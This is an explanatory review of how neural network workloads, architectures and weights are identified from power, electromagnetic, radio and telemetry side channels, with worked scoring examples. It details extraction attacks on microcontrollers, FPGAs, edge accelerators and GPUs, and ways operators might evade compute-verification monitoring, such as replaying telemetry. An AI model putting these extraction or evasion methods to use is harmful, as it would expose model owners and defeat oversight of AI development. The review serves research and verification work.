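# How accurately neural network workloads can be identified from power and other side-channel data

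## What a running neural network reveals, and how recognition is scored

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers, many of which multiply their input by a table of stored numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, while inference uses them unchanged to answer queries. Both usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and both change the current the chip draws, the magnetic field around its power cable, and its memory traffic. These are side channels, meaning physical or timing effects of a computation that reveal something about it without access to its data or code.

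Fingerprinting means identifying a workload, or some property of it, by comparing its side-channel signal with signals recorded earlier. The observer measures the signal, and the operator runs the workload. Researchers have reported accuracies above 95% for fingerprinting neural networks, but these figures cover quite different tasks, and many come from tests in which the operator was not trying to hide anything.

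### Why computation leaves a signal

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch moves a small electric charge. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for the power P that a chip draws:

P = αCV²f + P_static

V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, which determines how much charge it takes to switch all of it at a given voltage. α is the fraction of the logic that switches in a clock cycle. The last term is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches. Software affects α most directly, because a matrix multiplication switches far more of the chip than waiting for data does.

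The magnetic field around a GPU's power cable changes with the current in the cable. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recorded those changes with a three-dollar sensor placed a few millimetres from the cable. A GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution (a small filter that slides across an image), before it starts the next, and it idles briefly in between. The signal drops sharply at each pause, showing where one step ends and the next begins. In these recordings, the signal varied with the type of operation and the size of the input, but not noticeably with the particular numbers in the computation.

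In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe near a small NVIDIA chip to extract weights from its electromagnetic emissions. The probe sampled 20 billion times a second, compared with 47,000 for the cable sensor. They also measured leakage from a larger GPU a metre away, through glass. At that distance the emissions reach the antenna as radio waves.

Some side channels need no sensor. Chips contain performance counters, which are registers that count events such as memory reads or executed instructions. A layer of a given size reads a fairly predictable volume of data and takes a fairly predictable time. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack that deduced a network's architecture from the volume of memory accesses and the running time of each kernel (a program launched on the GPU). NVIDIA GPUs also report telemetry,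 or readings about themselves, through a software library called NVML. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and clock speeds. One reading a second is enough to follow a job that lasts minutes, but far too slow to separate layers.

A single power reading can't identify a workload. Kimpson and colleagues rearrange the formula above so that power equals the energy per operation times the number of operations per second, plus overhead. In one analysis of an older manufacturing process, the energy per operation ranged from 0.03 to 100 picojoules, depending on the number format and where in memory the data sits. Many low-energy operations per second can therefore draw as much power as a few high-energy ones. Classifiers instead rely heavily on the shape of the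 trace, which is a recording of a signal over time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ignore the absolute level of the current and use 30 features, most of which describe the frequencies in the trace.

### The phases of training and inference

Each training step has three parts. The first, the forward pass, runs a batch of examples through the layers and measures the error. The second, the backward pass, goes back through the layers to calculate how changing each weight would change that error. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Rahman and Tajdari. Both passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so the chip's arithmetic units limit their speed, and both draw high power.

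The optimiser update then adjusts the weights. It does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) to limit its speed. In their recordings, the update appears as a brief, deep dip in power. This dip is the clearest sign of training, since inference has no backward pass or update.

Large models train on many GPUs, which exchange the results of their backward passes over a network. The GPUs' power draw falls while they wait for this exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of roughly one second, with high power during computing and low power during communication, which produces a narrow line in the frequency spectrum of a facility's power. Training the language model Llama 3.1 405B moved a data centre's power draw by tens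 of megawatts almost instantly, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

Inference on a language model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The limit on each phase's speed depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte fetched from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a critical intensity for each chip, above which work is compute-bound (limited by how fast the chip can calculate) and below which it is memory-bound (limited by how fast memory can supply data).

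*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) reports that a laptop GPU, the RTX 3070, can perform 20.3 trillion operations and fetch 256 billion bytes a second, or about 79 operations per byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip fetches each weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is about one operation per byte, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. When the chip processes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it uses each weight 1,000 times per fetch.

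How prefill and decode differ in power draw depends on the hardware. The usual inference, as in *The Cost of Context* (2026), is that prefill draws high power briefly and decode draws lower power for longer. But on the RTX 3070 and a small embedded NVIDIA board, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* reports essentially the same average power in both phases, because moving data through memory uses much of the power budget. The limits on each phase also shift with the workload. According to *SPAD* (2025), very short prompts push prefill towards the memory limit, and large batches of simultaneous requests push decode towards the arithmetic limit. A classifier that relies on decode drawing less power will therefore fail on some machines. Total energy is a steadier measure, and *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that it rises almost exactly in line with the number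 of tokens generated.

### Four tasks that share a name

Researchers use "fingerprinting" for at least four tasks. The first is identifying a known model by matching a trace against those recorded earlier from a list of models. The second and third are recovering an unknown model's sequence of layers (such as a convolution, then an activation function, then pooling) and recovering the sizes of those layers, such as the width of a filter or the number of channels. The fourth is telling training from inference, regardless of which model is running. Recovering the weights, as in *Kraken*, is a separate task usually called model extraction.

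Suppose four invented studies, one for each task, all report 95%.

| Task | What the 95% counts | How good that is |
|---|---|---|
| Name one of 20 known models | Traces with the right name | Random guessing would score 5% |
| Recover the order of 40 layers | Layers with the right label | About 13% of networks come out entirely right |
| Recover three sizes for each of 40 layers | Sizes with the right value | About 0.2% of networks come out entirely right |
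| Tell training from inference, with training in 5 of every 100 traces | Traces with the right label | A detector that never reports training also scores 95% |

The 13% is 0.95 raised to the 40th power, and the 0.2% is the same calculation for 120 sizes. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors are not. For instance, the output of each layer must match the input of the next, and Maia and colleagues use that fact to correct their size estimates. Even so, their classifier labelled 96.8% of signal samples correctly but got every step right in only 40 of 64 test networks. The average recovered sequence needed corrections amounting to about 12% of its steps, which might be accurate enough for some purposes, such as stealing a network's design.

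It can be hard to tell which task a published accuracy figure describes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites 95% accuracy in "identifying AI training across ten different model architectures". The classifier may have had to pick the right architecture out of ten, in which case guessing would get about 10%, or only to separate AI training from other work, in which case guessing would get about 50%.

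### How to score a detector

In another hypothetical example, a detector examines 200 windows, each a few seconds of a power trace. Training ran in 40 of them and inference in the other 160.

| | Detector reports training | Detector reports inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training ran | 34 | 6 |
| Inference ran | 4 | 156 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the detector classified correctly, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of training windows that it flagged, here 34 of 40, or 85%. The false-positive rate is the share of windows without training that it flagged, here 4 of 160, or 2.5%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that held training, here 34 of 38, or 89%. Precision falls as training becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

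The F1 score for a class is twice the product of its precision and detection rate, divided by their sum. It is 0.87 for training and 0.97 for inference. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.92, and gives each class equal weight however many windows it has. A detector that never reported training would still reach 80% accuracy on these windows, but its macro-F1 would be 0.44.

This choice of average can change a result a lot. Maia and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.966 across twelve kinds of network step, with each kind weighted by its number of signal samples. Convolutions supplied three quarters of the samples. The classifier recognised 99.6% of the convolution samples, but only 51% of those from sigmoid and 56% of those from tanh, two common activation functions. If all twelve kinds are weighted equally, the average F1 falls to 0.79.

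Most detectors score each window and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more training but also raises more false alarms, so detection and false-positive rates should be reported together. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, sets the threshold at the score that 5% of permitted windows exceed in a calibration recording, then measures false positives on permitted work from a different day. Rahman and Tajdari report 98.9% detection at 3.1% false positives in their baseline test.

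Scores also depend on what a study counts as one item. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a complete optimiser step, and excludes windows that contain only part of a step from the detection rate. Other studies count whole runs or single samples of the signal.

Three more terms describe how hard a test was. In a closed-world test, every workload belongs to a class that the classifier learned to recognise. A held-out test uses models, devices or disguises that the researchers kept out of the classifier's training data. An adaptive operator knows about the detector and changes the workload to defeat it. A test can be both held-out and closed-world. For example, Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on language models absent from its training data, but every trace still belonged to one of the three classes it had learned (training, inference and non-AI work).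 Kimpson tests five ways of disguising training but states that the study does not include an adaptive operator.

### The spy and the inspector

In security research, the observer is an attacker. Maia and colleagues imagine one who wants to copy a valuable network, avoid paying for queries, or learn enough about a spam filter to get past it. The operator does not know about the sensor and runs the network normally, and the attacker can submit queries of a chosen size to get a clearer signal. The researchers state that their attacker makes no effort to get around countermeasures. An accuracy figure from this setting therefore measures how much information leaks when nobody tries to prevent it.

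In proposals to verify agreements on AI, the operator knows that the observer is an inspector. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls the inspector the Verifier and the operator the Prover. It treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule on training but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes power meters and other external sensors among six layers of verification, and aims for methods that hold up even against states determined to conceal violations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the potential power of large models might give some actors a strong incentive to evade such checks.

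The inspector has some advantages over the spy, because an agreement can require the operator to declare its workloads and accept a meter on the power supply. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could look at the code for a limited time, record the signals of permitted workloads during that time, and later investigate any departures from those recordings. But the operator chooses the clock speeds, the number formats and the timing of the work. If the readings come from the GPU's own telemetry, the operator may also control the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such software could replay readings from an authorised job while a hidden one runs.

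Scher and Thiergart estimate how easily an operator could disguise each difference between training and inference. Sudden power changes across many GPUs look cheap to avoid, for example by adding servers to a job gradually. Faking a chip's utilisation might make training about 20% more expensive, which they think a state could afford. For a while there was little evidence to check these estimates against. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published such a test, with 20 families of evasion strategy.

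## Bench tests on microcontrollers, FPGAs and edge accelerators

The earliest tests took place on laboratory benches, with a probe on or near a small chip that ran one network repeatedly. Researchers borrowed the methods from attacks on encryption, which recover a secret key from power or electromagnetic traces. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues showed that these methods could recover most of a small neural network, including its weights.

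### Recovering a whole network from a microcontroller

Batina and colleagues tested two microcontrollers (small processors that run appliances and sensors), an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They opened the Atmel chip's package to get a cleaner signal, held an electromagnetic probe close to the chip, and used its start and stop signals to align their recordings.

The networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through an activation function. The largest network had three hidden layers (the layers between input and output), with 6, 5 and 5 neurons. The observer could feed in known inputs but knew nothing about the layout or weights.

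Batina and colleagues identified the activation function on the Atmel chip from timing alone. They recorded 2,000 traces for each of four functions. ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds on average, and softmax took 814. Sigmoid and tanh took similar times, 189 and 185 microseconds, but tanh's times followed a more symmetrical pattern across positive and negative inputs.

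Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye from a single trace, because a multiplication and an activation function look quite different in it. The boundaries between layers were harder to see, since every layer repeats the same two operations. They had to locate these boundaries with the technique they also used to recover the weights.

### Correlation analysis on one multiplication

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input x by a secret weight w and stores the product. On these microcontrollers, the wires that carry data reset to zero before each instruction, so the signal grows with the number of ones in the binary form of the stored value. An observer can therefore predict the signal for any guess at w.

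In this invented example with whole numbers, the secret weight is 3. The observer sends four inputs, records the signal for each, and tests three guesses.

| Input x | Signal (arbitrary units) | Ones in x × 3 | Ones in x × 5 | Ones in x × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 33 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 21 | 57 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 29 | 52 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Correlation with the signal** | | **0.99** | **−0.52** | **0.43** |

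For example, 21 × 3 is 63, or 111111 in binary, which has six ones. The last row is the Pearson correlation between the predicted counts h and the measured signals t:

ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here h̄ and t̄ are the averages. The result is close to 1 when the signal rises and falls with the prediction, and the observer keeps the guess with the strongest correlation. The observer also doesn't know when the chip stores the product, so they repeat the calculation at every point in the trace.

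The real attack is harder because the weights are not whole numbers. The chip stores each product as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and 23 for the mantissa (the digits). An 8-bit chip handles such a number as four separate bytes, so Batina and colleagues correlated one byte at a time. They assumed that the weight's size was at most 5 and tried values in steps of 0.01, which left about 500 candidates. The mantissa alone doesn't determine the weight. For instance, 2.43 and 4.86 have the same mantissa and differ only in their exponent.

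Batina and colleagues used 1,000 traces for each of these tests. In one case, the attack recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625. An error that small hardly matters in a neural network, although it would make a recovered encryption key useless.

The same test finds the layer boundaries. The observer attacks a neuron twice, first assuming that it takes the current layer's inputs, then assuming that it takes the outputs of neurons already recovered. The wrong assumption produces a weaker correlation. The observer can then work through the network layer by layer, often reusing the same traces.

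Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019), in *CSI NN*, needed about twice as many measurements to recover a weight of 2.453 on the ARM chip, where the signal was noisier. They also extended the attack to convolutional networks. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, report that the copied networks lost only 0.01% accuracy for the perceptron and 0.36% for the convolutional network. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, disagree about the ARM result and list the 2019 study's weight extraction on a 32-bit microcontroller as unsuccessful.

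It is also unclear how far the method scales. Batina and colleagues argue that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the network. But the observer has to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far, so errors carry forward. In *SoK*, a 2024 review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated this and concluded that the spread of errors makes current weight-extraction methods inefficient. The 2018 study demonstrates each step on a handful of networks and weights. It doesn't give a success rate over a large test set, so its accuracy can't be compared with the 95% results elsewhere.

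### Naming a known network from its power draw

It is much easier to pick a network from a short list. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack*, ran six well-known image classifiers on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and measured its power 400 times a second. That is too slow to follow individual multiplications, but different architectures do different amounts of work. By their count, a convolutional layer needs this many multiplications:

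L × W × N × C × F² / S²

L and W are the length and width of the input, C is its number of channels, N is the number of filters, F is the filter width and S is the step by which the filter moves.

The classifier used only the mean, median and standard deviation of the power drawn while the network processed five images. It identified the right architecture 96.5% of the time on average, compared with about 17% for guessing. Xiang and colleagues then added three modified versions of each network, mostly with different final layers, and accuracy fell to 95.17%. The training data also included these modified versions, so the classifier wasn't tested on variants it hadn't seen.

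They also tried to recognise sparsity, the share of a network's weights that are zero. Developers often prune networks for small devices by setting unimportant weights to zero, which reduces computation and therefore power draw. In the 2019 paper, accuracy in recognising the sparsity of AlexNet, an early image classifier, averaged 54.25%, against 25% for guessing. The score for picking the right combination of four networks and four sparsity levels was 75.88%. Méndez Real and Salvador give 75.8% as the accuracy for AlexNet's sparsity, but they cite a 2020 version of the study, which may differ.

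Xiang and colleagues assumed that the observer knew the pre-training and pruning methods and had a list of existing architectures that included the victim's. They split the recordings at random, with four fifths for training and one fifth for testing, so both sets came from the same setup and the same images. Two of the three features depend directly on the absolute level of power, which could easily shift with another board or power supply. The 96.5% result therefore shows little more than that the six networks draw recognisably different power on one Raspberry Pi.

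### FPGAs and edge accelerators

Later studies tested chips that do many calculations at once. These chips are either FPGAs, whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture, or edge accelerators, which run trained networks inside cameras, phones and other devices. Parallel calculations overlap in the signal, which makes a single multiplication harder to isolate.

In one of the first FPGA attacks, *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) recovered the images that a network was processing and assumed that the observer already knew the network's structure. They measured the power of an FPGA as it slid the first layer's filters across handwritten digits. When neighbouring pixels are alike, little in the circuit switches and the power stays low, which reveals the background and so the outline of the digit. An observer who had first recorded the chip's response to chosen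 images could estimate individual pixels. A separate digit classifier recognised up to 89% of the recovered images, but this figure does not measure how well the observer could identify an unknown network.

Attacks on inputs have continued. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes recovering input and output classes from an FPGA and a Raspberry Pi, and also analyses language models on a newer Raspberry Pi. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, targets inputs on Google's Edge TPU.

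DeepEM, a 2020 attack by Yu and colleagues, aimed to recover the architecture of binarised networks, in which each weight takes one of only two values, on a Pynq-Z1 FPGA board. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, the time a layer takes is proportional to its number of parameters, so an observer can infer the type and size of each layer from an electromagnetic trace. Because several architectures may still fit the trace, the observer sends the victim network carefully chosen queries, trains substitute networks on the answers, and keeps the architecture whose substitute comes closest to the victim's accuracy.

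The best substitutes were between 1.1% and 26.2% less accurate than the originals, which included networks of 12 and 23 layers. These figures measure a substitute's performance, which can be good even if its architecture is partly wrong. Yu and colleagues narrowed the search by allowing only a few filter sizes and assuming identical hidden layers.

*Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* (Sharma, 2025) presents SNATCH, an attack on the Deep Processing Unit, Xilinx's proprietary accelerator design for FPGAs. Sharma trained a classifier on traces from a clone of the victim's device and used it to identify layers one at a time, so the observer would not need a list of complete networks. Sharma also tested the classifier on architectures absent from its training data and on a different device, two checks that most work in this area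 omits. The thesis abstract gives no accuracy for either test.

TPUXtract has the highest reported accuracy of the group. Kurian and colleagues targeted the Edge TPU, a Google chip whose internal design is secret. They removed the cooling fan and heat sink, scanned the surface with a probe in a 10-by-10 grid, and left the probe where the signal was strongest.

Kurian and colleagues decided against training a classifier in advance, which earlier attacks had done. For example, *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, used power and timing to attack the NVDLA accelerator. Kurian and colleagues note that this approach required training many models and that the attack covered only shallow networks. Training in advance is difficult because a layer's signal depends on the size of its input, which depends on every layer before it. With about 5,000 options per layer, a classifier would need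 about 25 million classes just to cover the second layer.

TPUXtract avoids this by recovering the network one layer at a time, from first to last. For the first layer, the observer runs every option on the chip, records a trace of each, and correlates each trace with the victim's trace at every position. The best match gives the layer's settings and its starting point in the victim's trace. With the first layer fixed, the observer runs every option for the second layer, and so on. Each layer has 5,528 options, made up of 432 convolutions, 48 depthwise convolutions (which filter each channel separately), 48 pooling layers and 5,000 fully connected layers. Each layer takes about three hours, so a 28-layer network would take three and a half days and the largest test network, with 242 layers, about a month.

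Average accuracy across 18 real image-processing networks was 99.91%, with no errors in 14 of them. Accuracy is the share of individual settings identified correctly, so the 99.67% for MobileNet V2 reflects one mistake among 308 settings, where a layer with 965 nodes was identified as having 963. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on a short list of networks, because the observer doesn't need to have seen the complete network before. However, every layer must be among the 5,528 options.

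The 99.91% accuracy also covers only the layers' settings, because Kurian and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the observer would guess the connections between layers correctly. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers take input from more than one earlier layer. An observer can tell from the trace that such a connection exists, but not which layer it comes from. Kurian and colleagues found a way to identify the source of some of these connections by setting weights in the victim's network to zero, but this requires interfering with the network and doesn't work for layers that simply join two inputs.

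Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, assumed that the observer already knew the network and asked how the hardware ran it. They built eight versions of a dataflow accelerator on a PYNQ-Z2 FPGA board, combining four degrees of parallelism with either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. This type of accelerator runs all layers at once, each on different data. Every version ran the same five-layer digit classifier.

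The sensor was a circuit on the FPGA that shared a clock with the accelerator. It detected small changes in supply voltage by their effect on signal speed. Lomet and colleagues collected 800 traces from each version, compressed each trace from about 129,000 samples to 40 numbers, and trained two classifiers. From a single trace, the classifiers identified the degree of parallelism 99.7% of the time and the number format about 94% of the time, compared with 25% and 50% for guessing. Averaging four traces raised both accuracies to nearly 100%. The training and test traces came from the same setup.

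### Conditions that made recognition easier

The table compares the attacks that tried to identify a network or its hardware settings.

| Device | What the observer had to find | Reported result | Source of reference traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi | One of 6 known networks | 96.5% accuracy | Same setup |
| Pynq-Z1 FPGA board (DeepEM) | Layers, with a few possible filter sizes | Substitutes 1.1–26.2% less accurate | None described |
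| Xilinx Deep Processing Unit (SNATCH) | Layers, one at a time | No figure in the abstract | Clone device |
| Google Edge TPU (TPUXtract) | One of 5,528 options for each layer | 99.91% of settings correct | Same setup |
| PYNQ-Z2 FPGA board | One of 8 hardware versions of a known network | 96.7% average from one trace | Same setup |

The reference traces usually came from the victim's own setup. Kurian and colleagues assume that an attacker can swap the unknown network for a known one on the same equipment. Horváth and colleagues list an identical profiling device, close access and a target without countermeasures among the general capabilities of attackers in this field. None of these tests included an operator trying to hide the network. Kurian and colleagues suggest obfuscation, such as adding dummy operations, but do not test it.

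The chips also ran little besides the neural network. In one attack on microcontrollers that Méndez Real and Salvador describe, the researchers switched off the other peripherals to make the power trace easier to read. Lomet and colleagues left Linux running on the board's main processor, which added noise, but the accelerator ran only one network, and the observer knew which one.

Many attacks also depend on repeated measurements. Batina and colleagues needed 1,000 traces with known inputs to recover a weight. On a shared FPGA, Moini and colleagues recovered images by averaging up to 6,000 runs of the same image, which Méndez Real and Salvador consider unrealistic because the victim would have to submit that image thousands of times. Attacks that recover coarser properties depend less on repetition. TPUXtract needs only one trace per option, and Lomet and colleagues could average traces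 even though each had a different random input.

Close physical access is the hardest condition to reproduce outside a laboratory. The microcontroller and Edge TPU attacks involved opening a chip's package or removing its cooling. Lomet and colleagues' sensor works without physical access, but the observer must be able to install a circuit on the same FPGA as the victim and synchronise it with the victim's clock.

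## Probe and antenna tests on graphics processors

On GPUs and other parallel chips, single multiplications are hard to isolate, but the pauses between a network's steps are easy to detect. An observer can often work out the order of these steps and how long each one takes without opening the chip, sometimes from outside the room.

The easiest task is still to pick a network from a list. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues ran 15 well-known image classifiers on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded devices, and held an electromagnetic probe above its chip. Their classifier identified the right network in 99% of 900 test recordings. The test networks had new random weights but the same architectures as the training networks, and they ran on the same device. The attack cannot identify an architecture that is not on the list.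 The researchers point out that the networks were easy to tell apart, often by running time. They had slowed the GPU's clock to 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its maximum.

### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

Maia and colleagues tried to reconstruct networks that their classifier had never seen. They labelled each moment of the signal with a type of step, estimated the sizes of each layer, and then adjusted those sizes so that neighbouring layers fit together.

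The observer needs only one query, but it must contain a large batch of inputs. With a single image, much of the GPU stays idle and the signal is weak. Adding images strengthens the signal until all the cores are busy. After that, more images only make each step take longer. Batches of 64 to 96 images were enough for networks that classify ordinary photographs.

To train the classifier, the researchers ran 500 networks containing 70,933 steps. Some networks were random combinations of layers, and others were variants of VGG and ResNet, two families of image classifiers. Deep-learning software can log when each step starts, but the log and the sensor run on different clocks. The researchers therefore gave the GPU a short burst of heavy work before each query, which left a spike in the signal that they could match to the log.

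The classifier is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a sequence both forwards and backwards. It takes 128 readings at a time, covering about 2.7 milliseconds, and labels each one. The surrounding readings help because some steps usually follow others. Simple rules then clean up the labels, for example by merging neighbouring steps with the same label and deleting any activation function that lasts longer than the convolution before it.

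A separate small network estimates each setting of each type of layer, such as the filter width of a convolution. Its inputs are the step's duration, the average signal in each of several equal slices of the step, and the same measurements for the following step. The later measurements help because the following step's workload depends on how much output the current step produces.

These estimates often contradict each other. To fix this, Maia and colleagues use an integer program, a method for finding the best whole numbers that satisfy a set of rules. If x* is the estimate of a setting and x its final value, the program minimises

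Σ(x − x*)²

over all settings in the network. The output of each layer must match the input of the next, and the first layer must match the input size, which the observer knows. Filter widths must be odd, and a convolution's output can't be larger than its input. Each convolution must also satisfy

s_out = ⌊(s_in + 2β − γ(k − 1) − 1)/α + 1⌋

Here s_in and s_out are the widths of the input and output, k is the filter width, and β is the padding (the number of extra pixels added at each edge). The stride α is how far the filter moves each time, and γ is the spacing between the pixels it reads. The brackets mean rounding down. The program keeps the estimates of α and γ fixed because letting them vary would make the problem much harder to solve, and they take only a few values in practice.

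Suppose the input is 32 pixels wide, α and γ are both 1, and the estimates are a filter width of 5, padding of 1 and an output width of 32. These estimates are inconsistent, because that filter and padding would produce an output only 30 pixels wide. Raising the padding to 2 would fix this with a penalty of 1, while narrowing the filter to 3 or reducing the output width to 30 would each carry a penalty of 4. The program therefore chooses a padding of 2.

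### How well the cable sensor worked

The test set had 64 random networks, most with 30 to 50 layers, as well as some smaller networks, LSTM networks and four ResNets. The table gives the F1 score for each type of step on two GPUs. For the GTX 1080, the researchers trained the classifier on data from one card and tested it on another card of the same model in a different computer.

| Step | F1 on Titan V | F1 on GTX 1080 |
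|---|---|---|
| LSTM (processes sequences) | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| Convolution | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Addition of two layers' outputs | 0.989 | 0.951 |
| Batch normalisation (rescales values) | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Fully connected | 0.846 | 0.887 |
| Max pooling | 0.806 | 0.751 |
| Average pooling | 0.499 | 0.900 |
| ReLU activation | 0.911 | 0.863 |
| Leaky ReLU activation | 0.646 | 0.874 |
| ELU activation | 0.594 | 0.901 |
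| Tanh activation | 0.648 | 0.543 |
| Sigmoid activation | 0.588 | 0.585 |
| **Average weighted by samples** | **0.966** | **0.945** |

Long, heavy steps are easy to recognise, and most mistakes involve short ones. The Titan V has the higher weighted average, partly because convolutions made up 75% of its samples, compared with 51% of the GTX 1080's. If each type of step counts equally, the GTX 1080 averages 0.85 and the Titan V 0.79.

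The size estimators were 96–97% accurate at predicting size settings on 1,804 convolutional layers. Each layer has five of these settings, so if errors were independent, the estimators would get all five right for about 85% of layers before the integer program made corrections.

Maia and colleagues also rebuilt seven well-known networks from their signals, trained the copies to classify small pictures, and compared their accuracy with that of the originals. Six of the copies came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on every GPU tested. Copies of the seventh, AlexNet, were more than three points more accurate than the original. A faithful copy should perform about the same, so these copies probably differed from AlexNet somewhere, and a copy can evidently perform well without having every layer right. The data used to train the reconstruction method also contained variants of VGG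 and ResNet, which makes the results for those families less impressive than the results for random networks.

The observer had to know the input size and own a similar GPU running the same software. To see how much the GPU mattered, the researchers trained the classifier on five cards and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy was 93.9% on a GTX 1080, when two of the five training cards were also 1080s, but only 61.3% on the older GTX 960. When the training data included every card, accuracy on the GTX 960 rose to 96.5%. All these tests used the same software versions.

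The sensor also can't show which step feeds which. Maia and colleagues assume that data passes through the steps in order, so the method doesn't handle networks with complicated branches.

### A device in a USB or HDMI port

Reaching the power cable usually requires opening the computer. Arefin and Serwadda (2024), in *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights*, avoided this by plugging a current sensor into an external port. The ports share a power supply with the GPU, so a sudden rise in the GPU's consumption slightly disturbs the power that reaches them. The sensor took up to 350,000 readings a second. It triggered no security alerts because it didn't use the port's data connection.

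Arefin and Serwadda report high accuracy in identifying the family of neural network running on a GPU, and they could also tell which video clip the GPU was displaying. Identifying a network's family is a coarser task than recovering its layers, and the observer needs earlier recordings of the workloads to be identified. But an office cleaner, for example, could install the measuring device without a password or tools.

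### Radio signals from the memory clock

The clock that times a GPU's memory gives off a weak radio signal. Memory traffic changes the strength of this signal, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit sound. In simplified form,

s_received(t) = s_clock(t) × s_network(t)

where s_network follows the memory traffic of the network. Layers of different types and sizes read and write memory in different patterns, so an antenna can pick them up from several metres away.

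*CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) measured the 1,700 MHz signal from an RTX 2080's memory clock with an antenna two metres from the computer, first with nothing in between and then behind a 16-centimetre drywall partition. GPU makers vary the clock's frequency slightly to reduce interference with other electronics, which spreads the signal over a wider band. An observer can measure this variation on a GPU of the same model, reverse it in the recorded signal, and then filter out more of the noise.

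Liang and colleagues read the traces of two networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye. A convolution's trace, for example, starts with strong oscillations, rises and falls in an arc, and ends with a gap. Short steps such as ReLU and pooling looked too similar to tell apart, so the observer had to infer them. If one convolution takes about half as long as the one before, a pooling layer between them probably shrank the image.

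Liang and colleagues estimated layer sizes from layer durations, but the durations of different layers sometimes overlapped. With an input 96 pixels wide, a convolution with 128 filters lasted 11,602 samples on average, with a standard deviation of 258. Another, with 64 smaller filters, averaged 12,316 samples, with a standard deviation of 394. An observer would need several runs to distinguish the two reliably. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and give no overall accuracy.

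### ModelSpy

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, automated this kind of attack and called it ModelSpy. They tested it on five consumer GPUs (the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti), using an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. The cards' memory clocks run above 6 GHz, the receiver's upper limit. But abrupt changes in memory traffic spread the signal over a wide band, and the researchers could detect the same network anywhere from 5 to 6 GHz. They chose 5 GHz, just below the usual range of Wi-Fi.

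The receiver takes 8 million readings a second. Software removes sudden spikes and averages the rest down to 10,000 a second, so a typical 0.12-second recording has about 1,200 readings. A neural network then compresses the recording twentyfold, analyses it as a whole to make up for some of the noise, expands it again and labels every time step. Eleven more estimators predict settings such as filter width at each time step, and the most common prediction within a layer becomes the final value for that layer.

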